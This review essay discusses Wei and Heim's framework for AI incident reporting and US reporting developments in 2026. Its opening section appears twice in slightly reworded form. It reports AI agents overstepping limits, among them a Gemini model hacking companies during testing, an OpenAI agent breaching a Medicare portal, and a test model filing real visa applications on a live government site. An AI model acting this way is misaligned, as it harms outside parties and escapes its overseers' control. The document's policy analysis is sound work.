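# Wei and Heim on incident reporting for general-purpose AI: lessons from nine safety-critical industries

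## The paper, its method and its seven design choices

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a responsible body about events that caused harm or could have. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the drug industry rely on it. For example, a pilot who almost lines up on the wrong runway files a report, and an analyst who compares it with similar reports might find that the lighting at that airport misleads crews. An incident reporting system is the standing arrangement that determines who may file a report, about what and to whom, and what the recipient does with it.

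General-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, can be used for many tasks in many sectors, but few arrangements exist for reporting incidents that involve them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examine how the United States might build such arrangements. They start from harms that have already happened, including a $25.6 million fraud, explosives attacks planned with help from AI, and a system's accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

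### Why testing before release is not enough

Wei and Heim doubt that the tests developers already run before release can catch the dangers. They cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable given enough time. They add that some of a language model's abilities may go unnoticed until after its public release, and that a general-purpose model is used in so many settings that its possible harms are hard to list in advance. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue similarly in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that misuse and ethical failures depend heavily on context, so many risks may appear only after deployment.

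This shows that testing will miss some problems, but not that reporting will catch them. If severe accidents are inevitable, as normal accident theory holds, no reporting system will prevent all of them either. Wei and Heim also mention other tools for use after release, such as further evaluations of deployed models. Their positive case for reporting rests on the experience of other industries, so its strength depends heavily on how they studied those industries.

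### Aims and history

Many people had already called for AI incident reporting, but Wei and Heim found that guidance was missing on institutional design, meaning the organisations, rules and norms that determine who does what. They set out to supply a vocabulary for these design choices and to say when each might suit AI. They offer "considerations" and do not recommend a single system.

The work began in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Wei was a Summer Fellow, and Wei and Heim finished it at RAND, the American policy research institute. A draft seems to have circulated early, because *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which appeared in January 2025, cites "Wei & Heim, 2024". Wei and Heim posted the full text with its appendices on 8 November 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a shorter version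 in its conference proceedings on 14 March 2026.

The evidence therefore dates from different times. The systematic search of the AI literature covers articles up to September 2023, the lists of laws and definitions date from May 2024, and the main text of the long version describes the situation as of July 2025.

The July 2025 text lists two governments that require incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. The published version, which is current to November 2025, adds South Korea and California, which had just passed its frontier AI law, SB 53. Wei and Heim do not explain why they include South Korea. The Korean act's requirements, as described in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, fall well short of a duty to report each incident. Operators of systems above a computing threshold must set up risk management that monitors and responds to safety incidents,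 and must submit the results of their safety measures to a minister.

China's entry is also debatable. Its 2023 regulation requires AI services to open complaint channels for users and report "illegal content" to the authorities, which is not the same as reporting harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out both countries. As of May 2026, it counts only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The length of the list therefore depends on how one defines an incident report.

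### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have caused harm but did not (a near miss). Other writers define incidents by their causes and call them "failures" or "accidents", which implies that something broke or that nobody meant it to happen. The effects-based definition also covers fraud in which a criminal misuses a model that works exactly as its developer intended, and harm during testing before release. Wei and Heim say their wording is not ready for use in a working system.

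Before an incident there is what they call an issue, a condition that makes harm possible. An issue is either a hazard, which is a capability or condition of the system itself, or a situation, which is a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do damage. The authors' own example of a near miss, a political deepfake, can be followed through all four stages:

- **Hazard.** A model still on its developer's servers can produce convincing video of real politicians. Testers may discover this by trying.
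- **Situation.** The developer releases the model to the public with that ability intact.
- **Near miss.** A user generates a fake clip of a candidate confessing to a crime, and social media platforms remove it before it spreads.
- **Harm event.** The clip spreads, and the candidate's reputation suffers.

Separating issues from incidents is useful in practice because different people find them. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone is found only if someone looks for it, through model evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Near misses and harm events leave traces that a user or bystander may notice. Someone who notices a harm may still not know that an AI system caused it, or which one.

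Other organizations define these terms differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so much of what Wei and Heim call a near miss is a hazard under the OECD's definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same disagreement across the field. The OECD and the EU define an "incident" as an event that has caused harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Anyone comparing incident counts from two sources has to check first how each one defines an incident.

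Wei and Heim exclude AI security incidents, in which an outsider attacks the AI system, because these may need different handling. They also exclude whistleblowing because, they argue, it often serves legal compliance and mostly yields information about things other than incidents. They leave out emergency and crisis response, as well as narrow AI systems such as self-driving cars, which existing sector rules may already cover. Security incidents are the hardest of these to separate out. Wei and Heim acknowledge that the types of incident can occur together, as when someone breaks a model's safeguards and property damage follows.

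### The seven design choices

Wei and Heim break any reporting system down into seven choices, which they call dimensions. They included a dimension if anyone specifying a reporting system would have to take some position on it.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning (use past incidents to prevent future harm) or accountability (hold those responsible for harm to account through corrective action or penalties, and so deter unsafe conduct) |
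| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Seven pairings of reporter and recipient |
| Type of incident | Safety (a system harms people, property or the environment outside it), rights (a system violates legal, civil or human rights) or security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary (generally no formal penalty for silence, sometimes a reward for reporting) or mandatory (the law requires a report, and silence may bring civil or criminal penalties) |
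| Anonymity | Open (everyone who gets the report knows who sent it), confidential (only a few trusted parties know) or anonymous (only the reporter knows) |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or to those affected, audit or investigation, regulatory action such as a fine |

Members of the public may report to a private database or to a government agency. Users may report to the company that makes or runs the product. An industry's employees and companies may report to an agency, as may third parties, such as a doctor who treats a poisoned farmworker or an expert who tests someone else's model. Governments may report to one another, usually to a higher level, as when a state reports to the federal government or a country reports to an international body.

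Most of these options can be combined. One system can accept both near miss and harm event reports, and its operator can both investigate and publish. Anonymity is an exception, because a given reader either knows a given reporter's name or doesn't. Wei and Heim also treat the policy goal as an either/or choice, because learning and accountability lead to opposite choices in the rest of the design. A company that expects a fine for what it reveals will not volunteer much. A government that wants both may therefore need two systems, although Wei and Heim accept that some real systems pursue both goals.

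Wei and Heim use "reporting" narrowly, to mean one-way communication from someone who knows about an incident to a body with oversight. Information sharing takes place among many parties on an equal footing, and disclosure goes from one party to many. Writers on AI often use the three terms interchangeably, which is one reason proposals for "incident reporting" can look alike but mean different things.

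### From 22 industries to 28 systems

To choose their industries, Wei and Heim searched Google Scholar for work on safety-critical fields and incident reporting and followed the references back. This gave them 11 "seed" articles, and from these they drew 22 candidate industries. An industry stayed in if it met four criteria:

- Information about its reporting systems was public.
- Academic studies, technical documents or official reports described those systems well.
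- At least two different types of party submitted reports.
- The systems did not exist mainly for emergency or crisis response.

Wei and Heim selected nine industries: nuclear power, civilian aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They excluded thirteen others, including finance, shipping, cars, chemicals and telecommunications, but do not state which criterion each one failed. They kept cybersecurity as a source of lessons even though AI security incidents are outside the scope.

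A separate review covered the literature on AI. Searches of three databases returned 537 articles, most of them plainly irrelevant. After screening titles and abstracts, and adding items found by hand, the first author read 81 in full and kept 54. Of these, 30 were academic or policy articles, and the rest were laws, voluntary frameworks and documents from existing databases. Wei and Heim then checked the 30 against their seven dimensions and found that only three discussed them all. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 left out what would happen after a report.

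The paper's claim of a gap in the literature holds up, at least for the period its search covered. Thirteen of the 30 articles failed to specify who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both. Judging articles against a framework that did not exist when they were written is a little unfair, but a proposal missing those details is incomplete by any standard.

Finally, Wei and Heim selected real reporting systems and classified each one along the seven dimensions. The resulting table has 28 rows: seven each for aviation and pharmaceuticals, six for nuclear power, four for pesticides, two for dams and one each for cybersecurity and rail. The rows cover 25 systems, because three appear twice to show how different groups report to them. The table has no rows for workplace safety or healthcare, where reporting is highly decentralised and sometimes irregular, and individual employers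 and hospitals do much of it. The authors draw on those two industries only through published studies.

### How much the method can bear

Wei and Heim chose industries that had robust, well-documented reporting, so their sample contains no industry that went without it or tried it and gave up. The comparison therefore cannot show that reporting made any of the nine industries safer, or which of the seven design choices were responsible if it did. Where Wei and Heim do claim an effect, they rely on separate studies of particular rules. The sample does include one failure, a US rail scheme that copied ASRS, aviation's admired voluntary reporting system, but did not win the railroads' support. I think it is one of the most useful cases in the paper, because the design stayed roughly the same while the industry changed.

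## The paper, its method and its seven design choices

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a responsible body about events that caused harm or could have. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the drug industry all rely on it. For example, a pilot who almost lines up on the wrong runway files a report, and an analyst who compares it with similar reports might find that the airport's lighting misleads crews. An incident reporting system sets the rules for who may file a report, about what and to whom, and for what the recipient does with it.

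Few incident reporting systems exist for general-purpose AI, which includes large language models and other systems that people can use for many tasks in many sectors. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine how the United States might build them. They start from harms that have already happened, including a $25.6 million fraud, explosives attacks planned with help from AI, and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

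### Why testing before release is not enough

Wei and Heim doubt that the tests developers already run before releasing a model will catch the dangers. They appeal to normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable given enough time. They add that some of a language model's abilities can go unnoticed until after its public release, and that a general-purpose model is used in so many settings that its possible harms are hard to list in advance. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue similarly in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that misuse and ethical failures depend heavily on context, so many risks may become apparent only after deployment.

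This shows that testing will miss some problems, but not that reporting will catch them. If severe accidents are inevitable, as normal accident theory holds, then no reporting system will prevent all of them either. Wei and Heim also mention other post-release tools, such as further evaluations of deployed models. Their positive case for reporting rests on the experience of other industries, so its strength depends heavily on how they studied those industries.

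### Aims and history

Many people had already called for AI incident reporting, but Wei and Heim found that guidance on institutional design was missing. By institutional design they mean the organisations, rules and norms that determine who does what. They set out to supply a vocabulary for the design choices and to say when each might suit AI. They offer "considerations" and do not recommend a single system.

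The work took about two and a half years to reach print. It began in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Wei was a Summer Fellow, and Wei and Heim finished it at RAND, the American policy research institute. A draft seems to have circulated early, because *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which appeared in January 2025, cites "Wei & Heim, 2024". Wei and Heim posted the full text with its appendices on 8 November 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a shorter version in the proceedings of its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, on 14 March 2026.

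The evidence therefore dates from different times. The systematic search of the AI literature covers articles up to September 2023, the lists of laws and definitions date from May 2024, and the main text of the long version describes the situation as of July 2025.

In the July 2025 text, Wei and Heim list two governments that require incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. In the published version, which is current to November 2025, they add South Korea and California, which had just enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53. They do not explain why they include South Korea. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the Korean act requires operators of systems above a computing threshold to set up risk management that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their safety measures to a minister. These duties fall short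 of requiring operators to report each incident.

China's entry is also debatable, because it depends on what counts as an incident report. Its 2023 regulation requires AI services to open complaint channels for users and to report "illegal content", rather than harm, to the authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, leave both countries out. As of May 2026, they count only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York.

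### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects, as an event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have caused harm but did not (a near miss). Other writers define incidents by their causes and speak of "failures" or "accidents", which imply that something broke or that nobody meant it to happen. The effects-based definition also covers fraud in which a criminal misused a model that worked exactly as its developer intended, and harm during testing before release. Wei and Heim say their wording is not ready for use in a working system.

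Wei and Heim use the term "issue" for a condition that precedes an incident and makes harm possible. An issue is either a hazard, which is a capability or condition of the system itself, or a situation, which is a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do damage.

Wei and Heim's example of a near miss, a political deepfake, can be traced through all four stages. Suppose an unreleased model can produce convincing video of real politicians. That ability is a hazard. It becomes a situation when the developer releases the model to the public with the ability intact. A user then generates a fake clip of a candidate confessing to a crime, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads, which makes this a near miss. Had the clip spread and ruined the candidate's reputation, it would have been a harm event.

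Separating issues from incidents is practical because different people find them. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone is found only if somebody looks for it, through model evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Near misses and harm events leave evidence that a user or bystander may notice. Even then, that person may not be able to trace the harm to an AI system, let alone to a particular one.

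Other organisations define these terms differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so much of what Wei and Heim call a near miss is a hazard in OECD usage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same disagreement across the field. The OECD and the EU use "incident" only when harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Anyone comparing incident counts from two sources first needs to check how each defines "incident".

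Wei and Heim exclude AI security incidents, in which an outsider attacks the AI system, because these may need different handling. They exclude whistleblowing because, they say, it often serves legal compliance and mostly yields information about things other than incidents. They also leave out emergency and crisis response, and narrow AI systems such as self-driving cars, which existing sector rules may already cover. The security exclusion is the hardest to apply because, as they acknowledge, security incidents can occur together with other types, for example when someone breaks a model's safeguards and property damage follows.

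### The seven design choices

Wei and Heim break any reporting system down into seven choices, which they call dimensions. To make the list exhaustive, they included every choice that anyone specifying a reporting system would have to make.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning (use past incidents to prevent future harm) or accountability (hold those responsible for harm to account through corrective action or penalties, and so deter unsafe conduct) |
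| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Seven pairings of reporter and recipient |
| Type of incident | Safety (a system harms people, property or the environment outside it), rights (a system violates legal, civil or human rights) or security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary (generally no formal penalty for silence, sometimes a reward for reporting) or mandatory (the law requires a report, and silence may bring civil or criminal penalties) |
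| Anonymity | Open (everyone who gets the report knows who sent it), confidential (only a few trusted parties know) or anonymous (only the reporter knows) |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or to those affected, audit or investigation, regulatory action such as a fine |

Members of the public may report to a private database or a government agency. Users may report to the company that makes or runs the product. Third parties, such as a doctor who treats a poisoned farmworker or an expert who tests someone else's model, may report to an agency. An industry's employees and companies may do the same. Governments may report to one another, usually upwards, as when a state reports to the federal government or a country reports to an international body.

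A single system can combine many of these options. It can accept reports of both near misses and harm events, and its operator can both investigate and publish. Anonymity is an exception, because an operator cannot both share the reporter's name with every recipient and restrict it to a trusted few. Wei and Heim also treat the policy goal as a choice between learning and accountability, because the two goals favor opposite options in the rest of the design. For example, a company will report little voluntarily if it expects to be fined for what it reveals. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems, although Wei and Heim accept that some existing systems may pursue both.

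Wei and Heim use "reporting" narrowly to mean one-way communication from someone who knows about an incident to a body with oversight. Information sharing takes place among many parties on an equal footing, and disclosure goes from one party to many. Writers on AI often use the three terms interchangeably, so two proposals for "incident reporting" can mean different things.

### From 22 industries to 28 systems

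To choose their industries, Wei and Heim searched Google Scholar for work on safety-critical fields and incident reporting and followed the references back. This gave them 11 "seed" articles, and from these they drew 22 candidate industries. An industry stayed in if it met four criteria:

- Information about its reporting systems was public.
- Academic studies, technical documents or official reports described those systems well.
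- At least two different types of party submitted reports.
- The systems did not exist mainly for emergency or crisis response.

Wei and Heim kept nine industries: nuclear power, civilian aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They excluded thirteen others, including finance, shipping, cars, chemicals and telecommunications, but do not state which criterion each one failed. They kept cybersecurity as a source of lessons even though AI security incidents are outside the scope.

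Wei and Heim separately reviewed the literature on AI. Searches of three databases returned 537 articles, many plainly irrelevant. After screening titles and abstracts and adding items from manual searches, the first author screened the full text of 81 items and kept 54. Of these, 30 were academic or policy articles, and the rest were laws, voluntary frameworks and documents from existing databases. Wei and Heim then coded the 30 articles against their seven dimensions. Only three articles covered all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not discuss what would happen after a report.

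The claim of a gap in the literature holds up, at least for the period the search covered. Of the 30 articles, 13 failed to specify who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both. It is a little unfair to judge the articles by a framework that did not exist when they were written, but a proposal missing either detail is incomplete by any standard.

Finally, Wei and Heim selected real reporting systems and classified each one along the seven dimensions. Their table has 28 rows: seven each for aviation and pharmaceuticals, six for nuclear power, four for pesticides, two for dams, and one each for cybersecurity and rail. Three systems appear twice because different groups report to them, so the table covers 25 distinct systems. Workplace safety and healthcare have no rows. Reporting in those industries is highly decentralised and sometimes irregular, and individual employers and hospitals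 do much of it. The authors draw on both industries only through published studies.

### How much the method can bear

Wei and Heim chose industries that had robust, well-documented incident reporting, so their sample contains no industry that managed without it, or tried it and gave up. The comparison therefore cannot show that reporting made any of the nine safer, or which of the seven design choices was responsible if it did. Where Wei and Heim do claim an effect, they rely on separate studies of particular rules. The sample does include one failure, a US rail scheme that copied ASRS, aviation's admired voluntary reporting system, but did not win the railroads' support. It is among the most useful cases in the paper because it tested roughly the same design in a different industry.

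Wei and Heim also draw their lessons partly from best practice and partly from common practice, but a practice may be common only because industries copy each other, as rail copied aviation, or because old laws remain in force. One of their findings also follows partly from the selection criteria. An industry qualified only if at least two types of party submitted reports, so it is not surprising that all nine collect reports from several kinds of people.

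Wei and Heim also write that eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases, citing their table of systems. The table shows such systems for only five. It lists only independent databases for cybersecurity and dams, and it omits the other two industries. The claim is probably still right, since the main text describes government reporting mandates in cybersecurity and healthcare, but a reader cannot confirm it from the table.

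The classification has its own weaknesses. Wei and Heim give each row of their table one policy goal, 15 of them learning and 13 accountability, so the table cannot test their statement that systems with both goals are rare, for which they cite earlier literature. They put the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System under accountability, which seems odd because it exists largely to help US health agencies learn about unexpected side effects. They also classified systems mostly from regulations, manuals and agency guidance, which describe how a system should work, and excluded news reports and material from industry organisations. The first author screened the AI literature, and the paper mentions no second reader.

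Wei and Heim rarely rank designs. If they did, most of these weaknesses would be damaging. They write that policymakers "can consider" an option or that a choice "may be appropriate", and they say the answers to several central questions are unclear, including whether aviation's voluntary model suits AI. They concede that their cases are centred on the US and may not transfer elsewhere. The method is good enough for laying out the options and giving working examples of most of them.

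Wei and Heim's most consequential concession is that they did no full cost-benefit analysis. They allow that some other form of governance might achieve learning or accountability better. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists limited cost among the benefits of a well-run system, arguing that companies pay only when an adverse event occurs and that regulators can match the paperwork to the event's severity. It also grants that such systems may be costly to establish and maintain. Settling the question would require records from working AI reporting systems, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI still lacks the institutions to collect them consistently.

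## Who reports, who receives the report and how reporters are protected

According to Wei and Heim, who should report incidents and to whom depends heavily on whether the reporting system is meant for safety learning or for accountability.

### Why two goals may need two systems

The people who know most about an incident are often at risk of a penalty. Wei and Heim suggest two separate systems, which could mean a voluntary channel like those of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and another through which citizens' reports lead to regulatory audits.

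The conflict is sharpest when the reporter might be to blame. A farmworker poisoned by a pesticide has no penalty to fear, and the same report can help scientists understand the chemical and inspectors find whoever sprayed it. Mandatory reports can also support learning. Airlines must by law notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents, and Wei and Heim class the NTSB as a learning system. It investigates accidents but has no regulatory power over the airlines.

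Wei and Heim claim that systems with both goals are rare. Their table allows only one goal per system, so the claim rests on two earlier works, a 2005 draft guideline from the World Health Organization and a 2010 study by Mills.

Several rows of the table seem to mix learning and accountability, so mixed systems may be more common than Wei and Heim suggest. They class two voluntary FAA programmes for aviation employees as learning, but list regulatory action among the possible consequences of a report. They class the reports that pesticide manufacturers must file as accountability, but the only follow-up they list is disclosure. They also class VAERS, the vaccine system, as accountability, which seems odd because it takes reports from patients, families and healthcare providers and is run by a public health agency, the CDC. The label may reflect the fact that a run of reports can lead to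 regulatory action.

### Who knows about an incident

A system's coverage is the range of people and organisations from whom it seeks reports. Wei and Heim argue that wide coverage matters most when no single party sees everything. Their clearest evidence comes from wildlife strikes, in which birds or other animals hit aircraft. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

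It would be hard to make the same estimate for AI, because AI incidents can be harder to recognise than bird strikes. The victim of a fraud, for example, may never learn that a model wrote the messages. Knowledge of a single incident can also be split among several organisations. Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script* how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google, the laboratory and the three companies might each have known part of what happened. The public learned of the incident nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment.

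Wei and Heim use pesticide reporting as their model of wide coverage. Pesticides can harm the people who spray them and the people who later eat the crop, so the reporting network includes farmworkers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories, poison control centres, most state governments, several federal agencies and international bodies. General-purpose AI may have equally long distribution chains and an even wider range of harms.

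An agency can reach many kinds of reporters through several systems or one. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps three systems for three kinds of nuclear facility. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different reporters. Separate systems let an agency ask each group the right questions, but a member of the public harmed by a chatbot would be unlikely to know which of eight programmes to use.

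In a European Commission poll, consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Wei and Heim infer that AI companies with direct contact with users need their own reporting channels. When the paper was written, some developers had no such channel, and some existing forms had no question about what harm had occurred. The need for these channels will grow if more firms build products on models that other companies developed, because users will then complain to a firm that cannot fix the model.

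The poll is a limited guide to AI because it covers people with a product to complain about. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake may have no relationship with the company whose model produced it. A public agency or an independent database may be the only obvious place for that person to report it.

### What volunteer databases lack

The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database are volunteer projects that collect reports of AI incidents from the public, filter them and publish the results. Wei and Heim call them good first steps, but say that they often lack the information needed to learn from incidents and that companies and governments have not committed to them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The databases can raise awareness of a harm, but they probably can't do much more to hold anyone responsible.

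A private database can do better if the industry takes part. Stanford University's directory of US dams and their failures draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional organisations and private collections. State, federal and industry engineers also helped write the guidelines for its incident notifications. An AI database with similar support could get records from inside companies.

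Without that support, a database can list only what someone has noticed and chosen to reveal. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems only from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in existing legal requirements. It also suggests that independent channels will remain useful after governments build official ones.

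### Regulators and other recipients

Wei and Heim find that mandatory company reports and complaints from the public usually go to government regulators, because regulators can act on them. Voluntary reports from companies or employees usually go to government agencies without regulatory power, which reporters may trust more because these agencies cannot impose penalties.

The table supports this pattern. Regulators run the systems in 11 of the 13 accountability rows, and the other two are the debatable VAERS rows. Bodies without regulatory power run the systems in 11 of the 15 learning rows. Some of this may be circular, since an agency's powers presumably influenced how Wei and Heim classed its system.

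Another reason to keep some reports away from a regulator is that a rising number of incidents can make the regulator look as if it is failing, so it may prefer not to ask for reports. Wei and Heim think other agencies are less exposed to this pressure. They use the NTSB as an example of how such an agency can win cooperation. It lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations, and companies join partly to gain access to the findings.

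Wei and Heim write that letting users and the public report to regulators has been shown to improve product safety, especially when reports may lead to enforcement. They cite only one article, from 2004, for the improvement, so the claim needs more support.

### Aviation's success and the rail copy

The best-known voluntary system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it for the FAA. Pilots and other aviation workers send their reports to NASA, which removes the details that identify them. Federal aviation regulations bar the FAA from using these reports in enforcement action, except when they concern accidents or criminal offences.

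The FAA also involved the industry in the design from an early stage. ASRS has since received more than two million reports, which NASA uses to issue regular hazard warnings. Wei and Heim cite research finding that the reports contain information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people trust the system and that analysts learn from it, although the number of reports does not measure how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

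The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat this success with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined by 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office report that Wei and Heim cite, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's neutrality and good reputation were therefore not enough to secure wide participation.

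Wei and Heim attribute the failure of C3RS to a lack of industry support. That support probably mattered more for C3RS than for ASRS, because railway workers can use C3RS only if their employer takes part, while pilots can file with ASRS without asking their airline.

### Whether the aviation model suits AI

Writers on AI often recommend the FAA's approach, but Wei and Heim say it is unclear whether it would work. Their reasons are of uneven strength:

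- **Competition.** AI developers are reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which investigators may need.
- **Many sectors.** An aviation report concerns aviation, but a language model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a school, so far more parties would have to take part.
- **Few unions.** Labour unions help run some FAA programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.
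- **Regulatory capture.** The FAA works closely with the airlines. A similar relationship in AI might lead officials to serve the companies they oversee.

The lack of unions is the weakest objection to copying ASRS itself, because unions are partners in other FAA programmes, not in ASRS. The objection about competition needs some updating, because developers have recently volunteered more information than Wei and Heim might have expected. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that in September 2026 OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what people intended) and disclosed six more incidents.

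Developers still control when they report and to whom. Fischer and Presta write that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A standing system with one known recipient would at least have made clear where to send the message.

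Another possibility, based on the rail case, is to let individual AI employees report without their employer's agreement. This would remove the company's veto, but it would come close to whistleblowing, which Wei and Heim leave out of their study, and employees would need strong protection.

### When to hide the reporter's name

Fear of reprisal or a damaged reputation is one of the main reasons people do not report. Wei and Heim cite research showing that this fear persists even when reports are anonymous. It can also reduce reporting within an organisation that has to pass reports on. Hospital staff, for instance, may report less to their employer if the law requires the hospital to send named reports to the state. Without confidentiality, people may also stop reporting the kinds of incident that reflect badly on them, which would change the mix of reports.

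However, investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter what happened next, and an anonymous accusation may be less reliable. Wei and Heim conclude that the right choice depends on who is reporting. Anonymity can suit citizens, outside experts and employees who were not involved in the incident, even when the goal is accountability. Employees who may share the blame can report confidentially, or openly if they have other protections. Companies that must report by law usually identify themselves, at least to the agency.

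ASRS combines the two approaches. NASA knows who filed a report, so it can ask the reporter questions before removing the name. This would be harder to copy for advanced AI because there are many thousands of pilots but only a few companies that develop the most advanced models, and a description of an unusual test might identify the company even without a name. Confidentiality would then depend on who sees the report and what they are allowed to do with it.

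### The US federal process in 2026

Those questions became urgent in October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. None of the applications went through, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

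The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

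The task force has no statutory authority to back its demand, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of a test. California's SB 53 does require reports of some incidents, but it defines them narrowly.

The day after the task force's meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and investigate root causes. They also set up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them. CISA's role in the wider effort is uncertain because it had no visible part in the task force, according to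 Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

By November the task force seems to have softened its approach. It met on 12 November to discuss standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the website of the software company Emergent, adds that officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. The officials reportedly feared that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. If that account is right, the government encountered Wei and Heim's conflict between learning and accountability within about a month.

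The proposed relief is much weaker than the protection ASRS offers. A task force without statutory authority can urge other agencies not to act against a company, but it cannot bind them, and a company may hesitate to admit fault on the basis of a 12-month recommendation. One of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The Pentagon does not regulate AI companies, but it buys from them, so they might still worry about what it learns.

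NIST is closer to NASA's position, since it writes standards and does not punish anyone. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, another part of the Commerce Department, might also be suited to receiving reports, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). NASA answers to the president too, so a link to the White House does not necessarily ruin a reporting system. The greater danger is that candid reports would reach officials who could use them against the company.

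### Reporting beyond the leading developers

The federal process concentrates on companies that develop advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this misses much of the risk in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They focus on New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of models that took large amounts of money and computing power to train.

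Matias and Zhang's main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The original developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so requiring developers to report will not reveal incidents there. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the businesses that supply and deploy AI systems. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting, as well as the computing power behind it.

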